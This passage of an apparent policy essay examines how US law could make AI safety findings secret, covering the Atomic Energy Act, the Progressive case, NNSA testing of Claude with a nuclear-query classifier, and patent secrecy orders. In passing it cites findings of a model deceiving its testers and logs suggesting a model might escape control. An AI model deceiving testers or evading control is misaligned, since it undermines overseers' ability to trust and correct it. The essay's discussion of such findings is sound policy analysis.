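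Withholding the method makes the conclusion hard for others to check. Babbush and colleagues consider this dangerous in itself, since cryptocurrencies depend on public confidence and an alarming, unsupported estimate could damage them almost as much as an attack would. They tried to solve the problem with a zero-knowledge proof, a technique that Goldwasser helped invent in the 1980s. The person making a claim and the person checking it exchange information repeatedly, and each exchange makes the checker more certain that the claim is true without revealing why. In practice, software carries out the exchange. The Google proof was meant to convince readers that the researchers had an attack of the stated size.

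The attempt went badly at first. Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that another team showed the original version could also "prove" false claims, and that the Google researchers had to correct it in April. The algorithm stayed secret for only a few days. Bischoff also reports a more basic objection, that hiding a method goes against the principles of science because other researchers cannot build on it.

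Anthropic and OpenAI divided their findings in a similar way in their joint statement, but they included no figures or a proof, so readers had to trust the companies or the government.

Independent reviewers with security clearances could also make a withheld finding credible by reading all of it and telling the public whether its conclusion is sound. Mingyan (Iris) Liu makes a related proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) about the June 2026 order on classified benchmarks, which measure models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency has a formal role in catching mistakes.

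Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the companies whose models they would test. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that receive advanced models early, since the order states none.

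She was writing about tests of new models, but the same reviewers could examine the reason for a pause. They would be only partly independent, because the centres work for the Defense Department and have close relationships with the agencies whose judgements they would be checking. They would probably catch technical errors, but it is harder to know whether they would publicly contradict the NSA. The review group that commented on Anthropic's lattice results has a different weakness, since it is closer to the companies than to the government. A panel with members from both kinds of body might do better than either.

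Kokotajlo himself ends up close to this position. His preferred compromise is for the public to know what the latest systems can do and for scientists to criticise the developer's case that they are safe, while terrorists do not get the weights. He would keep the model secret rather than the method, but the principle is the same.

Dividing a finding this way relies on three assumptions. The public and other developers must be able to act on the conclusion alone. An attacker must need the method, or at least gain much less from the conclusion than from the method. And someone the public has reason to trust must be able to vouch for the developer's claims. If all three hold, a developer can explain its pause without revealing much, and the government needs to classify only part of the finding.

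### The questions that divide them

Some of this disagreement is about values. People who trust elected governments more than companies will lean towards classification whatever the facts turn out to be, and people who fear concentrated power will lean against it. But the three positions also rest on different answers to factual questions, and better answers should change some people's minds.

People who want the state to decide have to show that the results of a company's private research can meet the ownership condition for classification. Otherwise, they need Congress to pass a new law or companies to keep agreeing to requests.

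How long secrecy lasts also matters to these arguments. Soghoian's depends on foreign researchers catching up soon. Altman's requires a secret to hold only until the most important systems have changed their encryption, which could take months for some companies and years for much of the government. A secret that lasted eighteen months would therefore be long enough for some purposes but not others.

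How outsiders interpret an unexplained pause also matters. If rival developers can infer enough to be careful and the public can infer enough to prepare, classifying the reason does little harm. But people may instead ignore the pause or panic. Reuters reported that the 2 December warning, which named no algorithm, set off a sharp fall in the price of bitcoin.

The answer depends partly on what a developer under secrecy may still say. If the law lets it announce that it stopped because of a serious danger, and name the general kind of danger, then people who want to classify findings and people who want to divide them may recommend almost the same thing. If the developer cannot even acknowledge that it is under an order, their recommendations differ greatly.

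Whether a finding's conclusion can be separated from its method probably depends on the kind of finding. Google's estimate could be split this way, at least in principle. Evidence that a model deceived its testers contains little that needs to be kept secret. The 1940 graphite measurement was a single figure, and a physicist who knew the conclusion already had the valuable part.

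## The Atomic Energy Act and information secret from its creation

The NSA had to ask AI companies not to disclose cryptographic findings. If the companies' models had instead found a better way to build an atomic bomb, the Atomic Energy Act would already have restricted what the companies could disclose, even if the models had drawn only on library books. Quist wrote in 2002 that the 1946 Act and its 1954 successor were the only US statutes ever to set up a programme to restrict the spread of information.

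### What Congress made secret

The Act's term for this information is Restricted Data. The definition, which the Department of Energy still uses, covers "all data" on how to design, make or use atomic weapons, how to produce special nuclear material, and how to get energy from that material. Special nuclear material is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, the bomb ingredients that are hardest to make. Data leaves the category only when officials declassify it or move it to another category.

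Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, a year after Hiroshima. Senator McMahon's original draft would have left basic science unrestricted and controlled only the related technical information. A witness told the Senate committee that the two ran into each other "in indescribable confusion", and the final Act controlled nearly everything. According to Quist, members of Congress also doubted that the Espionage Act was strong enough, especially after news of Soviet atomic spying in the United States and Canada.

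Congress rewrote the Act in 1954 because American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian reactor technology with friendly countries. It changed the definition of Restricted Data only slightly, adding the word "design" and replacing "fissionable material" with a term broad enough to include fuel for fusion reactors.

The more important change was to the test for releasing information. Under the 1946 Act, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then ran the nuclear programme, could declassify something only if publishing it would not adversely affect the common defence and security. According to Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, the Commission's second director of classification indicated that it was hard to reach that conclusion about any item. Since 1954 the test has been whether publication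 would create "undue risk", which leaves more room for judgement.

Restricted Data differs in two ways from information classified under Executive Order 13526. It is "born classified", meaning that anything that fits the definition is secret without an official having to decide so. The executive order also requires that the government own, control or have paid for the information, which makes it awkward to apply to AI companies, and Restricted Data has no such requirement. The Act does not forbid anyone to generate Restricted Data, but it does forbid passing it to people without authorisation. Quist points out that someone without a security clearance could originate such data and then have no right to possess it.

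In practice, classification is less automatic than the doctrine implies. *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, the Energy Department's current rules in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), allows only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and they must do so in writing. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, but the notice need not reveal any details.

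Under the same rules, information becomes Restricted Data only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk. Officials must consider whether the information is already so widely known among people familiar with the subject that classifying it would damage the classification system's credibility. Basic science, including mathematics and physics, is presumed unclassified.

Quist doubts that the Act allows officials this much discretion, since information that fits the definition is secret whatever they think of it. The status of a private discovery is therefore uncertain until the Secretary signs a decision, and a cautious company lawyer would treat it as Restricted Data in the meantime.

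### Intent, penalties and injunctions

The main criminal provision, the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, applies to anyone who has such data, lawfully or not, and discloses it to anyone else. The maximum sentence is life in prison if the person intends to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, and ten years if the person only has "reason to believe" that the data will be used in one of those ways. Disclosing the data with neither the intent nor the reason to believe is not an offence under this provision.

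Government insiders have less protection. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* covers present and former federal employees, contractors of any federal agency, and those contractors' employees. On a plain reading, this would include the staff of an AI company that sells its models to federal agencies. Prosecutors need to show only that the person knowingly gave Restricted Data to someone unauthorised, and knew or had reason to believe it was Restricted Data. An engineer at such a company could therefore commit an offence by explaining a nuclear finding to a journalist, even for public-spirited reasons.

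Prosecutors rarely use these provisions. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of ways to restrict AI development, gives the example of Ben-Ami Kadish, who was arrested in 2008 for passing documents to an Israeli agent. The documents included Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, but prosecutors charged him with espionage instead. Mark and Scher add that a trial over leaked secrets can force the government to reveal more of them, so officials often prefer to discipline the leaker quietly.

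The government can also act before publication. Another section of the U.S. Code allows the Attorney General to seek a court order against anyone the agency believes is about to violate the Act. Such an order is a prior restraint. Quist knew of only one case in which the government had taken a private party to court over Restricted Data after it refused to comply.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the writer Howard Morland prepared an article for the political magazine *The Progressive* explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and collected publicly available information. Zhang and Henderson describe the article as a synthesis that revealed a physics breakthrough not widely known at the time.

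The government sued, and on 9 March a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine and its staff from disclosing any Restricted Data in the article. On 28 March he gave his findings on a longer injunction in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979).

Government lawyers did not have to show that Morland had stolen anything. According to the opinion, as published by Issues in Internet Law, they argued that the case did not turn on whether a fact was already public, or even whether officials had once declassified it. They said the court should compare the practical effect of the earlier disclosures with that of the new one. Morland could write the article, but that did not mean anyone could have, and the danger came from setting out certain concepts together for the first time. The government also submitted an affidavit from the physicist Hans Bethe, which Warren called impressive.

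Warren granted the injunction. He doubted that the article would enable someone to build a hydrogen bomb at home, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner. He distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers, which were a history of past decisions and whose publication no specific statute had prohibited. He also weighed the harm to free speech from wrongly silencing the magazine against the chance that wrongly allowing publication would contribute to a nuclear war, which would end free speech along with everything else.

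This reasoning has a gap. The Act's prohibition applied only if the magazine had reason to believe that the data would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Zhang and Henderson observe that Warren seems to have assumed this once the government had shown that the information was potentially harmful. If they are right, the "reason to believe" condition protects almost nobody who publishes something dangerous, whatever their purpose.

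Documents from the dispute were then classified too. *The Progressive* asked Warren to lift the injunction, but his opinion in response was classified, so the defendants were not allowed to read it. According to Middle Tennessee State University's reference site on the First Amendment, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The Energy Department classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then disclosed the secret in a letter to another senator, and a newspaper published that letter too.

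The government dropped the case because there was little left to protect. The Seventh Circuit's decision of 1 October, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), reads only "Dismissed". No appeal court therefore decided whether Congress can make a private person's own work secret from its creation. Mark and Scher know of no other case in which a court has squarely addressed the question. Warren's ruling does not bind other courts, and it was preliminary and made in a hurry, with the government warning of nuclear war.

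### Private work that the government restricted

Most private parties complied without a lawsuit. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by Bethe, who later helped the government against *The Progressive*. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed their printing plates, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed.

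A closer parallel to the pause in cryptography research came in the mid-to-late 1960s, when the Commission asked four companies to stop their private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. The companies complied, but their permits gave them access to the government's Restricted Data, so they had accepted official control from the start. Anthropic and OpenAI reached their cryptographic findings without any such arrangement.

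KMS Fusion, a private company that worked on laser fusion, may be a better comparison, though the evidence is limited. Bryan Siebert, a former director of the Energy Department's classification office, recalled in Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, that officials had considered some of the company's technology classified in the early 1970s. Quist mentions questions in the same period about Restricted Data generated by an unnamed private company working on controlled fusion. If the government did order KMS to stop work and say nothing, that would be the closest precedent for giving an AI developer the same order. Neither account mentions such an order, and Siebert warned that Wikipedia's version of the story was "inaccurate in many ways".

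The best-documented restriction on a private invention concerns SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers. On 26 June 2001 the Secretary of Energy determined that certain privately generated information about it was Restricted Data. This was the first decision under the department's 1998 rules, which already required the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to decide such cases personally. *Secrecy News* at first reported that the government had never before classified private information under the Act, then corrected the report. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, then director of the classification office, recalled at least one other case, involving a technology similar to another laser method of separating isotopes. He gave no details of the company or the date.

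Weston-Dawkes also said there was "a long history" of officials approaching people in the private sector about work that needed review. The Commission had formalised part of this practice in a 1972 notice on isotope separation. Anyone who demonstrated a new method was to tell the Commission, so that officials could advise on classification. Researchers could pursue a method openly until it showed a reasonable potential for producing practical quantities of special nuclear material.

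That arrangement resembles the "first look" that the NSA reportedly wants in cryptography. Both depend on researchers recognising when a result is important enough to report. In isotope separation, researchers could measure how much material a process yielded, but it is harder to tell when mathematical work has become a practical attack on a cipher.

### Whether an AI model can contain Restricted Data

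Zhang and Henderson, both at Princeton University, argue that the Act could apply to AI models as it stands. If a model tells a user how to build a nuclear bomb, the developer may have communicated Restricted Data. The developer could not defend itself by showing that the model had pieced the instructions together from public sources, since Morland had done the same. They also cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information, and whose work the government classified.

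How the Act applies to a model may depend on how its developer releases it. If a company keeps the weights and lets people use the model through its own service, it can filter the answers, so perhaps only a particular answer would be Restricted Data. If it publishes the weights, users can remove or avoid most safeguards, so the weights, or the part that encodes the nuclear information, might be secret from the moment training put the information there.

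The argument on intent relies on Warren's approach. Developers have warned publicly that their models may soon pose nuclear risks, as Anthropic did in October 2024. Prosecutors could use such a warning as evidence that the company had reason to believe its model's answers would cause injury.

Some of this argument is persuasive. The offence covers documents, plans and other items "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data, and a file of weights that reliably yields a weapon design incorporates that design in an ordinary sense. The First Amendment may also be less of an obstacle than it was for Morland's article. Mark and Scher think it probably does not protect weights, because they are instructions to a machine and people do not use them to discuss ideas. A court might therefore find it easier to block the release of a model than the publication of a paper about it.

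The department's rules count against the broader version of the argument. Officials are supposed to ask whether classifying information would be credible, and a model trained on public text will mostly repeat things specialists already know. Classifying a private company's information also requires a personal decision by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary, who could hardly review every answer a chatbot gives. They would probably have to restrict a defined body of information or a whole model instead.

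Intent is the weakest part of the government's case. The Act requires reason to believe that the data "will be utilized" to cause harm, and a general warning about future models is weak evidence of that. Warren was deciding whether to stop an article he had in front of him, not whether to send anyone to prison. A criminal court would probably consider what the developer understood about the particular information. The case would be much stronger if government experts had told the developer that the model was revealing weapon secrets and the developer had released it anyway.

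A developer may also be unable to tell whether it has Restricted Data. Its staff can see that a model has produced something that looks like a bomb design, but without cleared specialists they may not know whether the design would work. If they ask the government, the answer may itself be secret, since confirming that a design works helps anyone trying to build one. A company that paused because of the design could probably say that it was worried about nuclear weapons, but it would take a serious legal risk by publishing the transcript to show that the worry was justified.

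Zhang and Henderson also ask what the Act leaves to the states. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, a bill that would have made developers liable if their models helped cause mass casualties with nuclear and other weapons. Zhang and Henderson think federal law may already give the federal government exclusive control over the risks of nuclear information, leaving states unable to regulate them. They want the federal government to set clear thresholds for when a model raises a question of nuclear secrecy, and to give developers a procedure for asking about it. Informal conversations may work for a few large companies, but smaller ones have no obvious official contact.

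### The government's nuclear tests of Claude

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, has security-cleared specialists, which AI developers lack. In April 2024 it began testing whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would give out dangerous nuclear information, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment.

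Because the testing was sensitive, the company did not disclose what the pilot found. It told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. The public could only draw conclusions from Anthropic's behaviour. Since the company kept both models on the market, presumably either the results were not alarming or Anthropic thought it could manage the problem with safeguards, but outsiders could not tell which.

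The NNSA and Anthropic later built one such safeguard together. After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. Officials had prepared the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

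The NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial conversations, and the NNSA checked that it had labelled them correctly. The classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported in August 2025 that the classifier labelled the other 5.2% harmless.

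Real conversations were harder to classify. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some users who were only discussing current affairs. Anthropic found that a further step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless.

The arrangement let Anthropic act on classified knowledge without having all of it. The staff who built the classifier needed to know which conversations to look for, but not necessarily why each sign mattered. A pause could work the same way. The NNSA might tell a developer that a model was too dangerous to release without revealing which of its answers were correct. The developer's executives would then have to trust the NNSA on the most important part of the reason.

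### Findings that would need a new law

Restricted Data covers only information about nuclear weapons and materials. If an AI model devised a new virus, broke a cipher or deceived its testers, the finding would not be Restricted Data, however dangerous it was. Officials cannot extend the category by analogy, because the Act states that the Energy Department has no power to restrict information beyond what this or another law grants. A finding from another field would fall under the Act only if it also concerned a nuclear subject. For example, the department presumes that information about the vulnerability of US nuclear weapons to sabotage is Restricted Data, which could include a flaw that an AI model found in the weapons' software.

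This special treatment has partly historical causes. Under the 1946 Act the government controlled everything from uranium mining to finished weapons, and it owned essentially all the fissionable material in the country. Nearly all new atomic information therefore originated inside a secret government programme, so treating it as secret from birth changed little for most people who produced it. Other military technology came largely from private companies, and officials had to actively classify it. AI is much closer to this second case because private companies train the leading models. A born-secret rule would apply to work that they now regard as their own.

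Quist quotes the philosopher Sissela Bok, who wrote in 1982 that the NSA had tried to extend the born-secret concept to cryptography "by voluntary agreement rather than by legislative process". The agency's 2026 requests also relied on voluntary agreement, at least until it drafted rules.

Mark and Scher conclude that no existing authority lets an agency classify AI research in this way and that Congress would have to create one. They rely on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. They offer the Atomic Energy Act as a model for such a law, though they do not specifically recommend making the new law a priority. The new law would let chosen agencies classify certain kinds of AI research, including research outside government, and would include a procedure for declassifying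 results.

The law would be harder to enforce than to pass, because to stop someone publishing, the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher point out that in the *Progressive* case everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas in September 2025 nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. They suspect that courts would be reluctant to block publication over speculative risks, even existential ones. A judge would probably be more willing to block publication of a usable attack on a cipher that banks rely on than of logs offered as evidence that a future model might escape control.

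Scher (2026) makes a more ambitious proposal in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which examines how countries could check one another's compliance with an agreement to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Under the draft agreement he works from, governments would ban some research and monitor closely related research. He lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, including registering monitored projects in advance and reviewing their results before publication. He leaves open exactly which research governments should restrict, but the main target would be work that makes frontier AI more capable.

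The Atomic Energy Act was meant to keep American knowledge from other countries. Scher's agreement would instead need countries to trust one another's restraint, perhaps by admitting inspectors from a shared international body. A developer that stopped work under the agreement might have to explain why to those foreign inspectors, even if the public heard nothing.

Anyone drafting either kind of law would face the difficulty that defeated Senator McMahon's first bill in 1946. He could not separate basic science from the techniques that depended on it, and safety findings are often just as hard to separate from methods for building AI. A useful report on why a model learned to deceive its testers would explain how developers trained the model. If a statute made advanced training methods secret from their creation, much of that report would be secret too, even though Congress did not intend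 to restrict research on deception.

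## Secrecy orders on patent applications

The Atomic Energy Act covers private work only if it concerns nuclear weapons or materials. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 has no such limit on subject, and it allows the US Patent and Trademark Office to issue a secrecy order, which forbids an inventor from disclosing an invention described in a patent application, even if the inventor worked privately without government money. The office cannot issue one to someone who never applies for a patent.

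A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited time. In return, the inventor must describe the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make and use it, and the patent office publishes the description. As Nestor explains in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, a 2026 article in the law journal *IDEA*, the government first issued secrecy orders in the First World War to keep such details from its enemies. It revived them in the Second World War, when it issued thousands. By 1951 the United States was about to sign a peace treaty with Japan, which would have ended the remaining wartime orders and exposed the applications, so Congress made the power permanent.

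### From application to order

About 25 examiners screen the roughly 600,000 applications filed each year, spending about two minutes on each, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), a report on a lawsuit by the examiners' union. They look for subjects on a list of sensitive technologies. The latest edition that the public can read in full dates from 1971 and includes chemical warfare agents, solar generators and inflatable boats. When the government released the 2009 edition, it blacked out almost everything except the headings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy 2018* (2018) notes that the true scope of the system is unknown because officials have not released the current criteria.

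The procedure for imposing a secrecy order depends on whether the government has a property interest in the invention, for example because it paid for the research. If it does, the test in the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* is whether the head of the interested agency thinks publication "might" be detrimental to national security. The test for a wholly private invention is stricter. If the Commissioner of Patents thinks publication might be detrimental, he or she shows the application to the defence agencies, which include the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments. An order then requires one of them to conclude that publication "would be" detrimental. In both cases the Commissioner must issue the order once the agency has given its opinion, and no judge reviews it first.

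*Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (Bremer, 1978) enclosed a copy of a secrecy order that the University of Wisconsin's patent foundation had received that year. The recipients could not disclose the invention "or any material information" about it to anyone who did not already know of it, including their own employees. They had to warn everyone they had already told, except foreigners and people abroad, whose names and addresses they had to report to the Patent Office without warning them. A permit issued with the order let them discuss the invention with federal officials responsible for such matters, and with the fewest possible trusted colleagues who were working on it for the government.

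*Agency Information Collection Activities* (USPTO, 2025) describes the three types of secrecy order that the Patent Office now uses. The mildest mainly prevents unlawful exports and lets the applicant file in certain foreign countries. Another requires the applicant to treat the application like any other classified document. The third is a general order for all other cases, including those from agencies outside the Defense Department.

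An order lasts one year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely by finding each time that the national interest still requires secrecy. In wartime or a declared national emergency, the agency does not need to make an annual finding. President Truman's emergency declaration of 1950 kept that exception in force until the late 1970s.

Examiners can keep assessing a secret application until it is ready for approval, and then they have to stop. The applicant can petition the patent office to lift or loosen the order, but the office passes the petition to a defence agency to decide. An applicant who loses can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The office expects about five petitions a year to lift an order, although more than 6,000 orders are in force. Petitions are probably rare partly because most orders cover work done by or for the government, so the applicants seldom have much to gain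 by objecting.

### Foreign filing, penalties and compensation

An inventor could get around the system by applying for a patent in another country, where the application would eventually become public. Anyone who makes an invention in the United States must therefore get a licence before filing abroad, or file in the United States first and wait six months. The Patent Office treats every American application as a request for this licence. An inventor who ignores the rule can lose the American patent, though the office can grant a licence retroactively for an honest mistake.

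Someone who breaks a secrecy order risks a fine of up to $10,000 and two years in prison. The office may also treat the application as abandoned, in which case the applicant forfeits any claim against the government over the invention.

Applicants can claim compensation for the damage a secrecy order causes and for any government use of the invention, but only after examiners have found that the invention would otherwise qualify for a patent. If the agency and the applicant cannot agree on an amount, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and the applicant can sue for more.

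Few inventors get much compensation. Nestor quotes a House committee's 1980 conclusion that the right to it "appears more illusory than real". The main reason, which patent attorney Hansen (2026) gives in the video *Your patent sucks*, is that inventors have to prove a loss, but a product that never reached the market has no sales record to prove it with. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, the Air Force paid $63,000 in 2015 to Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who had devised a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles.

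### How many orders there are

The Federation of American Scientists obtains and publishes the Patent Office's figures. The latest official table, in its *Invention Secrecy Activity*, ends with fiscal 2024, which closed on 30 September 2024. For fiscal 2025, Hansen gives the number of orders in force and the number of new "John Doe" orders, the Patent Office's name for orders on private inventors who had no government support. The count of other new orders in fiscal 2025 comes from a weaker source, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web page evidently updated since its original date. It gives 102 new orders and 30 that the office lifted, which accounts exactly for the change in the total.

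| Fiscal year | In force at year end | New orders | New "John Doe" orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 18 |

None of these sources covers fiscal 2026. IPWatchdog's report puts new orders at about 50 a year, which was right for 2020 but is much too low for 2024.

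None of the 356 new orders in 2024 went to private inventors, so the jump that year does not reflect a campaign against them. The Navy and the Air Force asked for 281 of the orders. The NSA asked for two, after asking for none in the previous four years, so it has hardly used this law recently to protect cryptographic secrets.

### Three orders on cryptographers

The NSA used the law more readily in the 1970s, when academics and small companies were beginning to do serious work on encryption. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied through its patent foundation for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep the device's principles secret. According to Wallerstein (1982), *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, the office did not justify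 the order, tell him how long it would last, or say whether he could appeal.

The office lifted the order in June 1978, after a public row over the case. Bremer wrote that the foundation had not used the formal procedure. The university's administrators had apparently used their contacts, and the agency that had asked for the order then changed its mind. He thought the most common ground for a formal petition was that the material was no longer secret because so much of it had already been published.

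The second order went to Carl Nicolai and his partners, who had invented a voice scrambler for telephones and citizens' band radio. The device cost about $100, far less than its competitors. According to Time, the NSA offered the inventors research contracts and then consulting work, and they declined both before the order arrived.

NSA staff disagreed about this secrecy order, according to the agency's declassified history, which is quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). Neither the research directorate nor the one that protects American communications wanted secrecy. One official argued that so much of the underlying technique was already public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The directorate that intercepts foreign communications disagreed, and the director, Admiral Bobby Inman, chose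 to "err on the side of national security". The Patent Office lifted the order in October 1978, after more protests and press coverage.

In the third case, Amos Fiat, Adi Shamir and Uriel Feige, of the Weizmann Institute in Israel, applied in 1986 for an American patent on a way for people to prove who they are without revealing the secret that identifies them. The method was an early practical use of zero-knowledge proofs, which Google's researchers used in 2026 to support their claim about quantum attacks. In January 1987 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order at the US Army's request. The inventors were not Americans, had done the work in Israel, and had already lectured on it in several countries. The office withdrew the order within days, after academics and journalists heard about it.

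In all three cases, the inventors had a simple story that newspapers could print and the government's critics could use. An order on a less familiar subject, or one that the inventor quietly obeyed, might have lasted for years.

### The voluntary review scheme

The disputes led academics and the NSA to look for another arrangement. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group first considered requiring researchers to send every cryptography paper to the NSA before publication. It rejected the idea, partly because its members, none of whom had sought or received a security clearance for the work, could not judge how much secrecy was necessary.

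The group instead recommended a voluntary trial, which began soon afterwards. Authors could send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly with any proposed cuts or delays, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by a five-person panel. The NSA's director would choose two of its members, and the President's science adviser would choose the other three. Authors and publishers could still ignore the result.

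Davida was the only member of the group to vote against the plan. He thought it was hard to separate basic research from knowledge about real systems, and he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and according to Wallerstein the parties resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might slip through, and it disliked reviewing papers that journals were already considering. Its fear proved justified, though the breakthroughs came from company laboratories rather than university departments.

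Wallerstein doubted that the model would suit other sciences. It worked in cryptography because the field had a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA had the expertise to read them, and few caused it difficulty. The agency still has the expertise, but the other conditions have weakened. After a mass release of results like OpenAI's in October 2026, someone would have to work out which ones were relevant to cryptography.

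### The constitutional objection

Nestor's main legal argument is that a secrecy order is a prior restraint. Since the government could not justify a prior restraint for its own classified documents in the Pentagon Papers case, she thinks it should be even harder to justify silencing private inventors about ideas that never came from the government.

She also says that inventors can hardly ever bring this argument before a judge. The Damnjanovics claimed in their 2014 lawsuit that the order had violated their right to free speech. By then the government had lifted it, and the court held that a past restriction gave them no standing to seek a ruling on that claim. Inventors who sue before they receive an order must show that one is imminent, which is nearly impossible when the criteria are secret. Those who sue while an order is in force may be able to argue their case in a closed court, but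 the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence or have the case dismissed.

Nestor searched a legal database and found only two relevant cases in which someone raised a free-speech objection. In one, the plaintiff could not identify any order against him. The Federation of American Scientists had already suggested in *Invention Secrecy 2013* (2013) that "John Doe" orders were especially vulnerable to such a challenge, but it knew of none that had reached a court.

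One of Nestor's supporting examples is weaker. In *Farag v. DTRA* (2007), a man who had applied to patent a cheap way of separating uranium isotopes asked a court to force the government to impose a secrecy order on him. The judge thought the danger from someone reading the application was "too remote and generalized" to give him standing. Nestor takes this remark to cast doubt on all secrecy orders. But the Defense and Energy departments had already declined to restrict the invention, and the judge was deciding only whether one man could sue.

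In reply, the government can point out that nobody has to apply for a patent, and that screening is a condition of getting a monopoly only the state can grant. According to a 1993 post on the Cypherpunks mailing list, the NSA similarly argued that Davida's patent application made the dispute a commercial matter rather than one of pure free speech. The government can add that Congress authorised the orders in a specific statute, which mattered to the judge who stopped *The Progressive*. It can also argue that the criteria must be secret because an adversary could piece together American weaknesses from harmless-looking details. Nestor accepts that some inventions are dangerous enough to justify a ban, so she thinks the Act as a whole may survive even if a particular inventor could win.

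The argument about choice would be stronger if inventors could withdraw their applications and publish instead. The 1978 order covered the invention itself as well as the patent, and gave Davida no such option. That makes the order look more like an ordinary ban on speech than a condition on a benefit. A court would probably still uphold an order on a new weapon, but might well have struck down the one on Nicolai's scrambler.

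Nestor wants Congress to let inventors sue after an order ends and to improve the procedures for hearing cases while the material is still secret. She also wants the Patent Office to publish a general version of its list. The British government released a similar list from 2008 with few deletions, which makes the blacked-out American one harder to defend.

### What an order could reach at an AI company

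Most safety findings would never come before the Patent Office, because test scores, logs of a model deceiving its testers, and decisions to stop a training run are not inventions. A mathematical attack on a cipher is not an obvious candidate for a patent either, since patent law excludes abstract ideas and a company has little use for the exclusive right to break someone else's encryption. The NSA could not have used the patent secrecy law to silence Anthropic or OpenAI about the weaknesses they found in 2026 unless they had applied for a patent on them.

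A safety technique is more exposed to a secrecy order than a finding of danger. A developer might pause a release because its model deceives people, invent a way to detect the deception from activity inside the model, and apply for a patent so that it can license the method to other companies. A defence agency could decide that the method would help foreign armed forces make their AI systems more reliable, or that publication would show an adversary how to evade it. Under a strict order, the developer could not share the method with its competitors or explain to the public why it now thought the model was safe to release. The cryptography orders of 1978 and 1987 all restricted tools for protecting people, and a similar order on AI might suppress the detection method while leaving the developer free to describe the deception.

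Developers can avoid a secrecy order quite easily by publishing the technique without seeking a patent. After the 1978 controversy, the NSA's director said that if the inventor had chosen to publish in academic journals "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". American law lets inventors publish first and apply within a year, though this may lose them the right to a patent in countries with stricter rules. A company that does research for the Defense Department has less freedom, because its contract may restrict publication and give the government a property interest in the invention.

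A secrecy order binds the applicant and people connected with the application, so a rival that finds the same method independently and never seeks a patent can still publish it. Several companies were making similar progress in cryptography in 2026, and an order on one of them would not have covered the others. The NSA's proposed right to a first look at significant findings would apply to all of them, whether or not they had filed for a patent.

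## Other ways a private finding can be made secret

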